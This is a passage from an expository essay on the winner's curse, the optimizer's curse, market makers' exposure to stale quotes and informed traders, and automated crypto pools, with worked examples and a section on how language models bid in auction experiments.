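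In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell explained the original example of the winner's curse, which came from auctions for offshore oil. Several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same tract of seabed. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest bid tends to come from a company whose estimate was too high. A company can therefore be right on average about all the tracts it bids for and still be too optimistic about the ones it wins. The 1975 paper *On Competitive Bidding* turned this argument into a formal model and found that it holds far more generally.

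Capen's team advised the company to bid only about 30% of what it thought a lease was worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Many managers disliked the advice because lower bids won fewer leases. The cost of overpaying often took five to ten years to appear, and by then the people responsible had been promoted or moved elsewhere.

It is less clear that oil companies as a group suffered from the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, compares two studies of the Gulf leases. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate, among other changes, and found that the companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 frequent bidders in their data would have earned more by bidding less, and Texaco would have done best by bidding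 15% of what it bid.

*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes other explanations. Companies lost money on average on tracts with seven or more bidders, but most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so the companies may have expected less competition. Some economists suspected that talk of a curse was a way to persuade rivals to bid less. Capen's recollections lend this some support. His research colleagues wanted to tell the whole industry about their strategy, and their vice-president recognised the plan as "legalized collusion".

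### How much to subtract

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and the amounts can differ. Most real auctions have elements of both. When companies bid on a house to resell it, most of its value is common, because they would all sell it in the same market.

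Suppose an item is worth *V*, and each of *n* bidders has an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between *V* − *e* and *V* + *e*. Their errors are independent. If *n* points fall at random on a line, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps that are equal on average. This line is 2*e* long, so the average gap is 2*e*/(*n* + 1). The highest estimate lies one gap below the top of the line, at an average of

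*V* + *e* − 2*e*/(*n* + 1) = *V* + *e*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

A bidder who wins because it had the highest estimate should therefore subtract *e*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) from that estimate to find what the item is worth on average. The formula works when the range of possible values is much wider than *e* and the estimate is not close to either end of that range.

Subtracting that much only avoids a loss. To make a profit, a bidder has to bid even lower and accept that it will sometimes lose to a rival. Kagel and Levin show that in equilibrium each bidder subtracts about *e* in total. If *e* is 12, the discount breaks down as follows.

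| Bidders | Needed to break even | Left as average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

The break-even correction grows with the number of rivals because beating more of them is stronger evidence that the winner's estimate was too high. A bidder who beats six rivals learns that six other estimates were probably lower, compared with one for a bidder who beats a single rival. Bidders may still be tempted to bid more in a crowded auction because it is harder to win. That makes sense when values are private, because what an item is worth to a bidder who wants it for itself doesn't depend on what others think of it. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company might feel fine about beating two or three others for a tract, but should feel "ill" about beating 50.

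The earlier worked example had errors of up to $30,000 either way on a house. With independent errors of that size, the highest of four companies' estimates would be $18,000 too high on average, and the highest of seven would be $22,500 too high. Real iBuyers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use much of the same sales data. If they all overlook the same fall in prices, the winner's estimate will be closer to the others, but the losers would have overpaid too.

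The winner's loss also depends on the payment rule. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the runner-up's. Suppose four bidders, each with an *e* of 12, naively bid their own estimates. The winner would lose 7.2 on average in a first-price auction but only 2.4 in a second-price auction, because the second-highest estimate is less extreme. With seven bidders, the average losses would be 9 and 6.

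### How people bid

In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (1983), Bazerman and Samuelson describe auctioning jars of coins and paper clips to business students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8, but the students didn't know that. Across 48 auctions, the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01, even though the students' average estimate was only $5.13. Kagel and Levin point out that a handful of extremely high bids influenced the result and that the students had no chance to learn from their losses.

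The same two researchers later devised a task with no rival bidders, which Thaler describes in full. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know what it is worth to them and accept any offer of at least that much. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and $75 to the buyer, so an offer between the two should make money.

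The task has the same proportions as Akerlof's used-car example, and the reasoning fails in the same way. On average, a company whose owner accepts an offer is worth only three quarters of that offer to the buyer, so the best offer is zero. More than 90% of participants still made a positive offer, mostly between $50 and $75, and playing for real money made little difference.

Practice did not help much either. Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll had 69 business students do the task 20 times each, and told them after every round what the company was worth and how much they had made or lost. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less. The others' average bid rose slightly towards the end.

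Kagel and Levin ran auctions in which they controlled the size of the errors and told bidders the results after each round. The bidders started with a cash balance and had to stop when it ran out.

| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Profit predicted in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Experienced, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Experienced, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

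Among the inexperienced bidders, 40% went bankrupt, and 82% of the highest bids were above the break-even level. Experienced bidders did better in small groups, but the same people lost money when they had more rivals. According to Thaler, they bid more aggressively in the larger groups when they should have bid more cautiously.

Construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in similar experiments. Dyer, Kagel and Levin think the managers avoid the curse at work by using rules of thumb that suit their trade but don't carry over to an unfamiliar auction. Bidding software could have the same weakness. A fixed discount fitted to auctions with three or four bidders would be too small for an auction with seven, even if the software valued every item as accurately as before.

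In an experiment by Avery and Kagel, inexperienced bidders bid much as if they ignored what winning implies about the prize's value. Two bidders each see one of two numbers between 1 and 4, and the prize is worth the sum of the two. The winner pays the loser's bid. A naive bidder who sees *x* ignores what winning implies, assumes the other number is average, and bids *x* + 2.5. In equilibrium each bids 2*x*, because a bidder who only just wins must have a rival with about the same number. *Cursed Rationalizability*, a 2026 theoretical paper that uses the experiment as a test case, reports that inexperienced bidders bid about 1.13*x* + 2.64, which is statistically indistinguishable from the naive rule. Experienced bidders moved only part of the way towards the equilibrium, to 1.34*x* + 1.99.

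If both bidders follow the naive rule, the winner's profit is *x* − 2.5. The winner loses money whenever the higher of the two numbers is below average, and makes money otherwise. Losses are largest when the prize is worth little, because each bidder assumes the other's number is average even though the other's low bid should have ruled that out.

### How language models bid

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, last revised September 2026) ran more than 1,000 auctions among language models for *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. All the bidders in an auction used the same model and were told to maximise their expected profit. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they varied the number of bidders in common-value auctions.

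| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners in profit | Winner's average profit, second-price | Winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Like people, GPT-4o lost more in auctions with more bidders and less when the winner paid the runner-up's bid. Comparisons suggesting that it lost more than people do are shaky because the reported human results differ. Shah and colleagues cite human losses of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven from Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiments. Kagel and Levin's survey of that work gives a profit of $4.32 in groups of three or four and a loss of $0.54 in groups of six or seven.

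The design also makes it hard to tell which mistake GPT-4o was making. The paper says that the item was worth between 20 and 29 and that each bidder's estimate could be wrong by up to 20 either way. Any estimate from 9 to 40 is consistent with every possible value, so it gives the bidder no information, and more than three quarters of estimates fall in that range. A bidder who knew the range of values could have bid 20 without risking a loss. GPT-4o's losses with seven bidders imply an average winning bid of about 30, more than the item could be worth. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o put far too much trust in a poor estimate, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model could make the finer correction for the number of rivals.

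The researchers tested four other models in three-bidder auctions and measured the percentage by which each model's bids differed from the theoretical ideal.

| Bidder | Error in first-price common-value auctions | Error in second-price common-value auctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 15% |
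| People | 48% | 18% |

These percentages are rough. Most rest on about 30 auctions, the human figures are reconstructed from published averages, and the paper's formula for the ideal bid assumes a much wider range of values than the models faced. The most informative result is for GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, which works through a problem at length before answering. In private-value auctions its bids were almost perfect, with errors of 0.2% or less when values were independent. In common-value auctions it did better than the other models but still made substantial errors. A model can apparently master the rules of an auction without accounting for what winning would imply about the item's value.

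All five models are now old. The newest, GPT-5-mini, dates from August 2025, and there appears to be no published common-value test of a model released in 2026. The best current models could easily derive the correction for the highest of *n* estimates, but it is still unknown whether they apply it unprompted when a user asks them to buy something.

Two studies from late 2026 deal with other bidding errors. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave four older models the same auction in two forms. In one, each model submitted a single sealed bid and the winner paid the second-highest bid. In the other, the price rose step by step, and each model only had to decide whether to stay in. GPT-4o bid an average of 3.3 below its true value in the sealed-bid auction and 0.5 below in the rising-price auction. Gemma 3 27B's shortfall fell from 5.3 to 0.3.

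Each bidder in that experiment knew exactly what the item was worth to it, so the winner's curse could not arise. The models also could not see when their rivals dropped out, which would be useful information in a common-value auction because a rival who leaves early probably had a low estimate. Some changes to the prompt improved the bids without improving the models' written plans, and others changed the plans without improving the bids, so a sensible-sounding plan gives a supervisor poor evidence that an agent will bid sensibly.

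Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six small reasoning models an item's value, a menu of bids and the chance of winning with each, and asked them to choose the bid with the highest expected profit. When the length of their reasoning was tightly limited, wrong answers cost the models 7–17% of the available profit on a set of eBay prices. They tended to pick the highest bid on the menu, sometimes after correctly calculating that another was better. When allowed to reason for longer, five of the models recovered at least 91% of the extra profit that the calculations added over answering at once. This task has no common value either, because the item's value stays the same whether or not the bidder wins, but a tendency to bid high would presumably make the winner's curse worse in auctions that do have one.

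A related problem arises when AI agents bid for work, because the agent that most overrates its own ability can win the job. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that auctions parts of a problem to different models. On a visual mathematics test, its results were 4.0% below those of a single model when bids were uncorrected, and 2.0% above when the system adjusted them for overconfidence. Bidding too cautiously also reduces earnings. *MarketBench* (2026) simulated auctions for 93 tasks using models' estimates of their own chances of success. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions and earned $0.006 per task, compared with the $0.385 it would have earned with perfect knowledge of its abilities.

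### Choosing the best-looking deal

A buyer can suffer a similar loss even with no rivals and no informed seller. Suppose it estimates the profit on ten houses and buys the one with the highest estimate. That house probably ranks first partly because the buyer overestimated its profit, so the actual profit will tend to be lower than the estimate. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

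If the estimates are right on average, the chosen option's estimate must on average be at least as high as its true value. This is because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than that option's true value. The chosen option's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option, which averages zero.

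The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. If an iBuyer's errors have a standard deviation of $10,000, the house it values most highly out of ten identical ones will look $15,400 better than it is, on average.

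The overstatement is smaller when one option is clearly better, because the buyer is then more likely to choose it on its merits. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an overstatement of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raises this to 0.54, even though the buyer picks the best option 73% of the time.

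Shared errors also reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the buyer will choose it. If the errors always match, this falls to 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average. A valuation model that misses a city-wide fall in prices makes the same error on every house there, so choosing among those houses does not make the error worse, but choosing between cities does, because the buyer will favour the cities where its model is most out of date.

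### Shrinking estimates towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and combine it with what the buyer already knew about such deals. In the simplest case, the buyer moves every estimate part of the way towards the average:

shrunk estimate = average + *w* × (estimate − average).

The weight *w* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the estimates are very accurate, *w* is close to 1 and the buyer barely adjusts them. If the errors are large compared with the real differences between deals, *w* is close to 0 and the buyer relies mostly on the average.

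Suppose the true profit on the available houses averages zero, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation. Then *w* is one half. Among ten houses, the highest estimated profit will be about $21,800 on average. The buyer should cut that to $10,900, which is what such a house really earns on average.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change the ranking. The buyer picks the same house but no longer expects too much from it, which affects how much to offer and whether to buy. The ranking can change if some estimates are noisier than others. An unusual house with a very high but unreliable estimate may drop below an ordinary one.

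Shrinking an estimate towards the average does not remove the winner's curse. In the example with errors of up to 12, every value across a wide range was equally likely, so there was no useful average to shrink towards. Each bidder's estimate was already the best guess available before the auction, yet with four bidders the winner's was 7.2 too high. A buyer has to shrink its estimate and then allow for what it would learn from outbidding its rivals or from the seller's acceptance.

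The method also depends on using the right average profit. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, asks where the probabilities the method needs are supposed to come from. Past deals are the obvious source, but they may describe a market that no longer exists. If the true average profit falls from zero to −$10,000 and the buyer keeps shrinking its estimates towards zero, those estimates will be too high.

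| Situation | Estimated profit on the best of ten | After shrinking towards $0 | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average still $0 | $21,800 | $10,900 | $10,900 |
| Average now −$10,000, estimates up to date | $11,800 | $5,900 | $900 |
| Average now −$10,000, estimates also stale | $21,800 | $10,900 | $900 |

If only the average is stale, the shrunk estimate is too high by (1 − *w*) times the $10,000 fall, or $5,000 here. Noisier estimates make this worse. If the errors had a standard deviation of $20,000, *w* would be one fifth and the shrunk estimate would be $8,000 too high. A buyer that rightly gives less weight to its individual valuations therefore relies more on an up-to-date average.

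The optimizer's curse can also arise from using a separate average for each neighbourhood. Some averages will be further out of date than others, and a buyer looking for the best deals across a city will be drawn to the neighbourhoods whose averages are most inflated.

Ben-Haim's alternative doesn't need an average. The buyer sets a minimum acceptable profit, then picks the deal whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its typical error before the profit falls below that minimum. Suppose the minimum is $5,000, and one house has an estimated profit of $20,000 with a typical error of $15,000, while another has an estimated profit of $15,000 with a typical error of $5,000. The first estimate could be too high by one typical error and the second by two, so the buyer chooses the second house. This protects the buyer against noise, but the buyer still needs to know how large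 its errors usually are, and a change in the market can make that figure out of date too.

The buyer can also estimate the average from its current deals. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a family of methods that can learn the average from the data instead of fixing it in advance. In the example above, the mean of ten estimates would usually be within about $4,500 of the true average, and more deals would narrow the gap. But if the estimates all come from the same stale model, their mean will be stale too, and the buyer will need recent sale prices from outside the model to correct it.

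## Market makers and quotes that have gone out of date

A market maker offers anyone the chance to buy or sell the same thing, such as a company's shares, whereas an iBuyer only buys and makes each offer to one owner. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $99.95 (the bid) and sell one at $100.05 (the ask). If one customer sells to it and another buys from it, it makes the $0.10 difference, called the spread, without having to predict whether the share price will rise.

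Software now sets most of these quotes and can change them many times a second. A market maker earns very little on each trade but may make thousands of trades a day, and exchanges record all of them. This makes losses from out-of-date offers easier to measure in financial markets than in housing.

### A quote as a free option

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. People usually pay for options, but in 1983 the economists Copeland and Galai pointed out that market makers give them away when they post quotes. The ask lets anyone buy at a fixed price and the bid lets anyone sell at one, so whoever learns news first can trade on whichever quote is profitable.

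If good news makes the share worth $100.30 while the ask is still $100.05, the first person to buy gains $0.25 and the market maker loses $0.25. That buyer is an informed trader, someone who trades because they know the quoted price is wrong. If the value rises only to $100.04, the quotes are out of date but nobody can profit from them. In general, if the value has moved by *Z* and half the spread is *s*, an informed trader gains

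|*Z*| − *s*

when that is more than zero, and otherwise doesn't trade.

The option is worth more when prices are volatile and when the quote stands for longer, because both make large moves more likely. If each second's price change is independent of the one before, the typical move grows with the square root of time, so a quote that stands four times as long typically faces moves about twice as large. An iBuyer's offer is the same kind of option, and homeowners may have days to use it.

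### The spread that pays for informed traders

A market maker doesn't know which traders are informed, so it has to charge everyone for the option through the spread. In 1985 Glosten and Milgrom showed that competing market makers would need a spread even if they had no running costs and did not mind the risk of holding shares.

Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability. Of every 100 traders, 20 know which it is, and they buy if it is worth $110 and sell if it is worth $90. The other 80 trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, and half of them buy and half sell regardless of the share's value. If the market maker quoted $100 for both buying and selling, it would break even on those 80 on average and lose $10 to each of the 20.

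The market maker can do better by asking what a purchase implies. If the share is worth $110, 60 of the 100 traders buy (all 20 informed traders and 40 others). If it is worth $90, only 40 buy. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth $110 from 50% to 60%, and the average value of a share that someone wants to buy is

0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102.

By the same reasoning, a share that someone wants to sell is worth $98 on average. The break-even quotes are therefore $98 and $102. The market maker loses $8 to each of the 20 informed traders and gains an average of $2 from each of the other 80, so its losses and gains each total $160.

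If 40% of traders are informed, the market maker has to quote $96 and $104 to break even. Ordinary traders then pay $4 each instead of $2, and in a real market some of them would stop trading. The informed share would rise and the spread would have to widen again, much as falling prices drove out the owners of good cars in Akerlof's example.

Each trade also changes the next quote. After someone buys at $102, the market maker's best estimate of the share's value rises from $100 to $102. With 20% of traders informed, its next break-even quotes are a bid of $100 and an ask of about $103.85.

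### Private knowledge and speed

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, informed traders know something the market maker cannot find out. A market maker can also lose money on public news if someone trades on it before the quote changes.

Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago. When their price jumps, quotes on other exchanges for funds that track the same index go out of date. Market makers see the jump too and send messages to cancel their old quotes, while other firms send messages to trade at them. Each exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the other firms can profit only if their messages arrive before the cancellations.

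Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that somebody profits from an out-of-date quote even when every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment. If ten equally fast firms react and one of them is the market maker, one message to cancel competes with nine to trade, so the market maker loses nine times out of ten. Faster equipment helps a firm only until its rivals buy it too, which leads to an expensive arms race. The three estimated that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and one fund was worth about $75 million a year.

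Their remedy is to have exchanges collect orders for a very short time and then fill them at a single price. A market maker could then cancel an old quote before the orders were filled. If several firms still wanted to trade at an out-of-date price, they would have to outbid one another, and being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter. Such auctions would not protect the market maker from traders with private knowledge, because without that knowledge it would have no reason to cancel its quote.

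A dealer often can't tell whether a customer has private knowledge or is merely faster. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) describes how quoting software can allow for both. After each trade, the dealer revises its estimate of the right price, and it can revise more when the customer has accepted a price that looks bad for them. If a dealer bids well below what it thinks an asset is worth and someone sells anyway, the seller may have private information or a speed advantage, or the dealer's estimate may be out of date.

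Their equations also show that an informed trade costs a dealer more when it already has a large position. A dealer that holds nine units and buys a tenth from an informed seller will lose money on all ten when the price falls. It also can't freely lower its quotes to sell the stock, because some customers use lopsided quotes to work out what the dealer is holding.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

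For a long time nobody could count the races, because ordinary exchange data include completed trades but not failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts to trade and cancellations that arrived too late. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

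For the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The six most active firms won 82% of the races, mostly by trading against quotes posted by firms outside the six.

The average race was worth only about £2. The winners' profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of the value of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the value of trades outside races, which is about 53p on a £10,000 trade. Traders paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper.

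Market makers lost money on the trades they made in races and earned a modest profit on the rest. Even the fastest firms showed this pattern, which fits the argument that speed gives little protection when rivals are just as fast.

The researchers estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. The estimate assumes that other exchanges resemble London's. The London data are also more than ten years old, and the technology and the firms may have changed a good deal since then. They are still good evidence that a quote can be costly even when it is out of date for far less than a thousandth of a second.

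### Exchanges whose price moves only when someone trades

Some cryptocurrency exchanges use automated market makers, which leave their quotes unchanged for much longer. An automated market maker is a program that holds a pool of two assets and trades with anyone at a price based on the amounts in the pool. Its price changes only when someone trades, because it does not use news or prices from elsewhere.

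*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) studies four such pools on Ethereum, a blockchain that processes transactions in batches about every twelve seconds. The pools trade ether, Ethereum's currency, against a digital token worth about a dollar. If the price of ether jumps on Binance, a large conventional exchange, a pool keeps offering the old price until the next batch. It can't withdraw the offer or refuse a trade.

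In the simplest design, the program keeps the product of the ether and dollar amounts constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and $200,000, so its price is $2,000 per ether. The price elsewhere then rises 2% to $2,040. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences between markets, buys ether from the pool until its price also reaches $2,040. The arbitrageur pays $1,990 for about 0.985 ether, which is worth about $2,010 elsewhere. The arbitrageur therefore gains roughly $20, and the pool's owners lose it.

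This loss has the name loss-versus-rebalancing, because it compares the pool with an investor who makes the same changes to their holdings at the up-to-date market price. Milionis and colleagues introduced it in 2022. For a pool worth *W* and a price move of *r*, the loss is approximately

*W* × *r*² ÷ 8.

Here that is $400,000 × 0.02² ÷ 8 = $20. If σ is the annual volatility of the price, the average loss over a year is *W*σ²/8. For other designs, it is

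½ × σ² × *P*² × |*x*′(*P*)|,

where *P* is the price and *x*′(*P*) measures how quickly the pool's holding of ether changes as the price changes. A pool that trades large amounts for a small change in price is attractive to ordinary customers, but it also loses more to arbitrageurs.

The loss depends on the square of the price move, as it did for the home buyer whose model missed rises and falls. A 4% move costs this pool about $78, almost four times as much as a 2% move. Adadurov and colleagues estimate ether's annual volatility in the summer of 2026 at 47.8%. At that level, a pool of the simplest kind would lose about 2.9% of its value a year, which its fees would have to cover.

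Faster updates reduce the pool's losses when it charges a fee. An arbitrageur then trades only when the price has moved by more than the fee, and small moves are often smaller than that. The formula doesn't show this benefit because it leaves out the effect of fees on arbitrageurs. Without fees, one large loss every twelve seconds equals, on average, the total of twelve small losses a second apart, as long as the price changes are independent.

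### Updating sooner or screening traders

A market maker with more freedom than these pools can protect itself by updating its quotes sooner or by refusing customers who seem likely to be informed. Adadurov and colleagues worked out how much of one would make up for a lack of the other. In their model, a share *θ* of would-be traders are informed and the market maker turns away a share *η* of those. It breaks even when

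(1 − *θ*) × *s* = *θ* × (1 − *η*) × *A*(*s*).

The left side is what ordinary traders pay, where *s* is half the spread. *A*(*s*) is the average loss to an informed trader who gets past the screening. It is the average of |*Z*| − *s*, counted as zero when the price has moved by less than *s*. A quote that stands for longer is exposed to larger moves and so has a higher *A*(*s*).

The equation gives the same answer as Glosten and Milgrom's reasoning in the earlier example. The value there is always $10 away from $100, so *A*(*s*) is 10 − *s*. With 20% of traders informed and no screening, 0.8*s* = 0.2 × (10 − *s*), which makes *s* $2. If the market maker turns away half the informed traders, *s* falls to $1.11. The spread shrinks by 44% rather than 50%, because the informed traders who remain each make more when the spread is narrower.

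The researchers calculated that between June and August 2026, the price of ether on Binance moved an average of 1.880 basis points over twelve seconds and 0.292 over one second, which is 84.5% less. When informed traders are rare, a market maker that updates its quotes every twelve seconds would have to turn away the same 84.5% of them to offer the same spread as one that updates every second without screening. If 70.6% of traders were informed, it would have to turn away 87.8% of the informed traders.

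If price changes were independent and normally distributed, the average move would grow with the square root of time. Going from twelve seconds to one would then reduce it by 1 − √(1/12), or 71.1%. The actual reduction is larger, mainly because the price moves in occasional jumps and didn't change in 73% of seconds. A market maker that updates its quote every second therefore usually loses nothing to price changes, while one that updates every twelve seconds is much more likely to be caught by a jump. Price changes also tended to continue in the same direction from one second to the next, which accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 13-point difference.

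The jumps also affect how wide the spread has to be. The researchers calculated the break-even half-spread, in basis points, for a twelve-second quote without screening.

| Share of traders who are informed | If price changes followed a normal distribution | With actual price changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| 75% | 2.26 | 2.24 |
| 90% | 3.36 | 3.82 |

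When few traders are informed, the spread is narrow and moderate price moves cause most of the losses. The normal distribution overstates how common these moves are, so a market maker that relies on it is too cautious. When most traders are informed, the spread is wide and only large jumps exceed it. The normal distribution understates how common those jumps are, so the market maker would charge too little in the most dangerous market.

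If a price trend leads the market maker to expect a rise of 1 basis point before its quotes next change, it should raise both its bid and its ask by that much. Widening the spread would make every customer pay for an error that the market maker could have corrected. Shifting the quotes made little difference for ether, because past price moves were of little use for predicting the next twelve seconds.

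#### Evidence from the pools

The 84.5% is a calculation from Binance prices, not a trial of a faster exchange, but the pools' own trades support the idea that traders exploit old quotes. If they do, those who trade in the direction of a recent price move should get better prices. Adadurov and colleagues found this pattern when the price had moved by more than 10 basis points in the previous minute. Traders who followed the move paid a spread 11.1 basis points lower on average than those who traded against it, and their trades were on average at better than the current market price.

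The gap was in the same direction in all four pools. To check that it wasn't a coincidence, the researchers shifted the record of price trends by an hour or more, so that it no longer matched the trades, and repeated the comparison 500 times. In these shifted comparisons, the gap never exceeded 1.1 basis points. The market moved no further in the real traders' favour in the five seconds after a trade, so their advantage came entirely from the old price they got and didn't require them to predict anything.

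Ethereum sometimes misses a batch for technical reasons, so a pool's quote stands for 24 or 36 seconds instead of 12. These misses have nothing to do with the market, so they show the effect of extra delay. The estimates imply that doubling the time since a pool's last trade makes the price move it has missed about 36% larger, close to the 41% that the square-root rule predicts.

#### How far to trust the comparison

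Turning away six out of seven informed traders would be hard, and harder than the model suggests, because the model assumes that screening costs nothing and never rejects an ordinary customer. If the screen also turned away a fifth of ordinary customers, the market maker would have to reject about 87.6% of informed traders to match the faster one. But it could reject fewer if the screen were best at catching the trades that cost it the most.

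The benefit of speed is also uncertain because the model assumes that faster updates don't attract more informed orders. In an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, one-second updates increased the number of trades by arbitrageurs by 535%. If the number of informed orders rose by that much and each cost the market maker 84.5% less, the total loss would fall by less than 2%. This estimate is too pessimistic if arbitrageurs trade smaller amounts when the price has moved less. Even so, the 84.5% is the reduction in the expected price move facing each order, and it may greatly overstate the reduction in a market maker's total losses.

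The researchers also don't know what share of traders was informed. They could show only that it was probably no more than about 26%, based on how often buying and selling cancelled out within a minute. The screening result stays between 84.5% and 85.2% for any share up to that limit, but the spread depends heavily on the share, as the table shows.

### When informed traders help the market maker

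Informed traders cost a market maker money, but the market maker also learns from their trades what the asset is worth. In the example with a share worth $90 or $110, suppose the true value is $110 and 20% of traders know it. The market maker's estimate passes $109 after eight more purchases than sales, which takes 40 trades on average. If 40% of traders are informed, the spread starts out twice as wide, but the estimate passes $109 after only four more purchases than sales, which takes 10 trades on average.

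In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) simulated a market in which this second effect often outweighs the first. Four software market makers learned by trial and error how to set quotes, and only two of them received a rough signal of the asset's true value. They traded with simulated customers, and the researchers varied the share of those customers who were informed. The figures below are the four market makers' combined average winnings, in the simulation's own units.

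| Share of customers who are informed | Calm market | Volatile market |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.18 | −7.95 |
| 5% | 4.49 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 9.92 | 6.76 |
| 50% | 12.66 | 4.93 |
| 90% | 14.92 | 3.99 |
| 95% | 13.33 | 11.47 |
| 99% | 14.03 | 2.69 |
| 100% | 12.46 | 12.82 |

When hardly any customers were informed, the price could move far from the true value and stay there. The market makers built up large holdings at the wrong price and lost heavily when it corrected. When more customers were informed, the price stayed close to the true value and the market makers could earn their spread safely. Their average spread had almost no relation to the share of informed customers, so they didn't achieve this by charging more.

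Most of the improvement comes from the first few per cent of informed customers. Beyond 10%, the calm market improves slowly and the volatile market shows no clear pattern. Its drop from 11.47 to 2.69 between 95% and 99% is probably due more to chance in how the software learned than to any real effect of informed trading.

The result also depends on how the simulated informed customers behave. In Adadurov and colleagues' model, informed traders trade only when they can profit. In the simulation, they buy more when the price is too low and sell more when it is too high, but when the price is right they still trade as often as anyone else and pay the spread, so market makers can make money even when every customer is informed. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, market makers facing only informed customers would have to quote $90 and $110 and would earn nothing.

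In a 2025 model by Barucci and colleagues, market makers instead do worse as more of their customers are informed. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin attribute the difference to the source of the price. Barucci's market maker sets its quotes around an outside price, so it has less to learn from its customers. In the simulation, trading itself determines the price, and without informed customers nothing moves it back towards the true value.

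The Ethereum pools are closer to the simulation in this respect, because only trading sets their prices. One of the four pools reflected 60% of a price move on Binance within the same twelve-second batch and 96% within a minute, and arbitrageurs' trades caused much of that adjustment. If the pool could exclude arbitrageurs, its price would drift away from the market's. A market maker that reads Binance's prices already has the information those trades provide, so it gains much less from them.

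## Insurance and lending when the worst risks choose the cheapest price

Two drivers who pay the same premium can cost their insurer very different amounts, whereas a share costs a dealer the same whoever buys it. The value of a loan likewise depends on who has to repay it. Insurers and lenders are also committed to their prices for much longer than market makers are. A motor policy typically runs for months or a year, and a loan for several years.

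### Customers who know their own risk

In insurance, the buyer often knows more than the seller, the reverse of Akerlof's used-car market. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) analysed a market where customers know how likely they are to have an accident and insurers don't.

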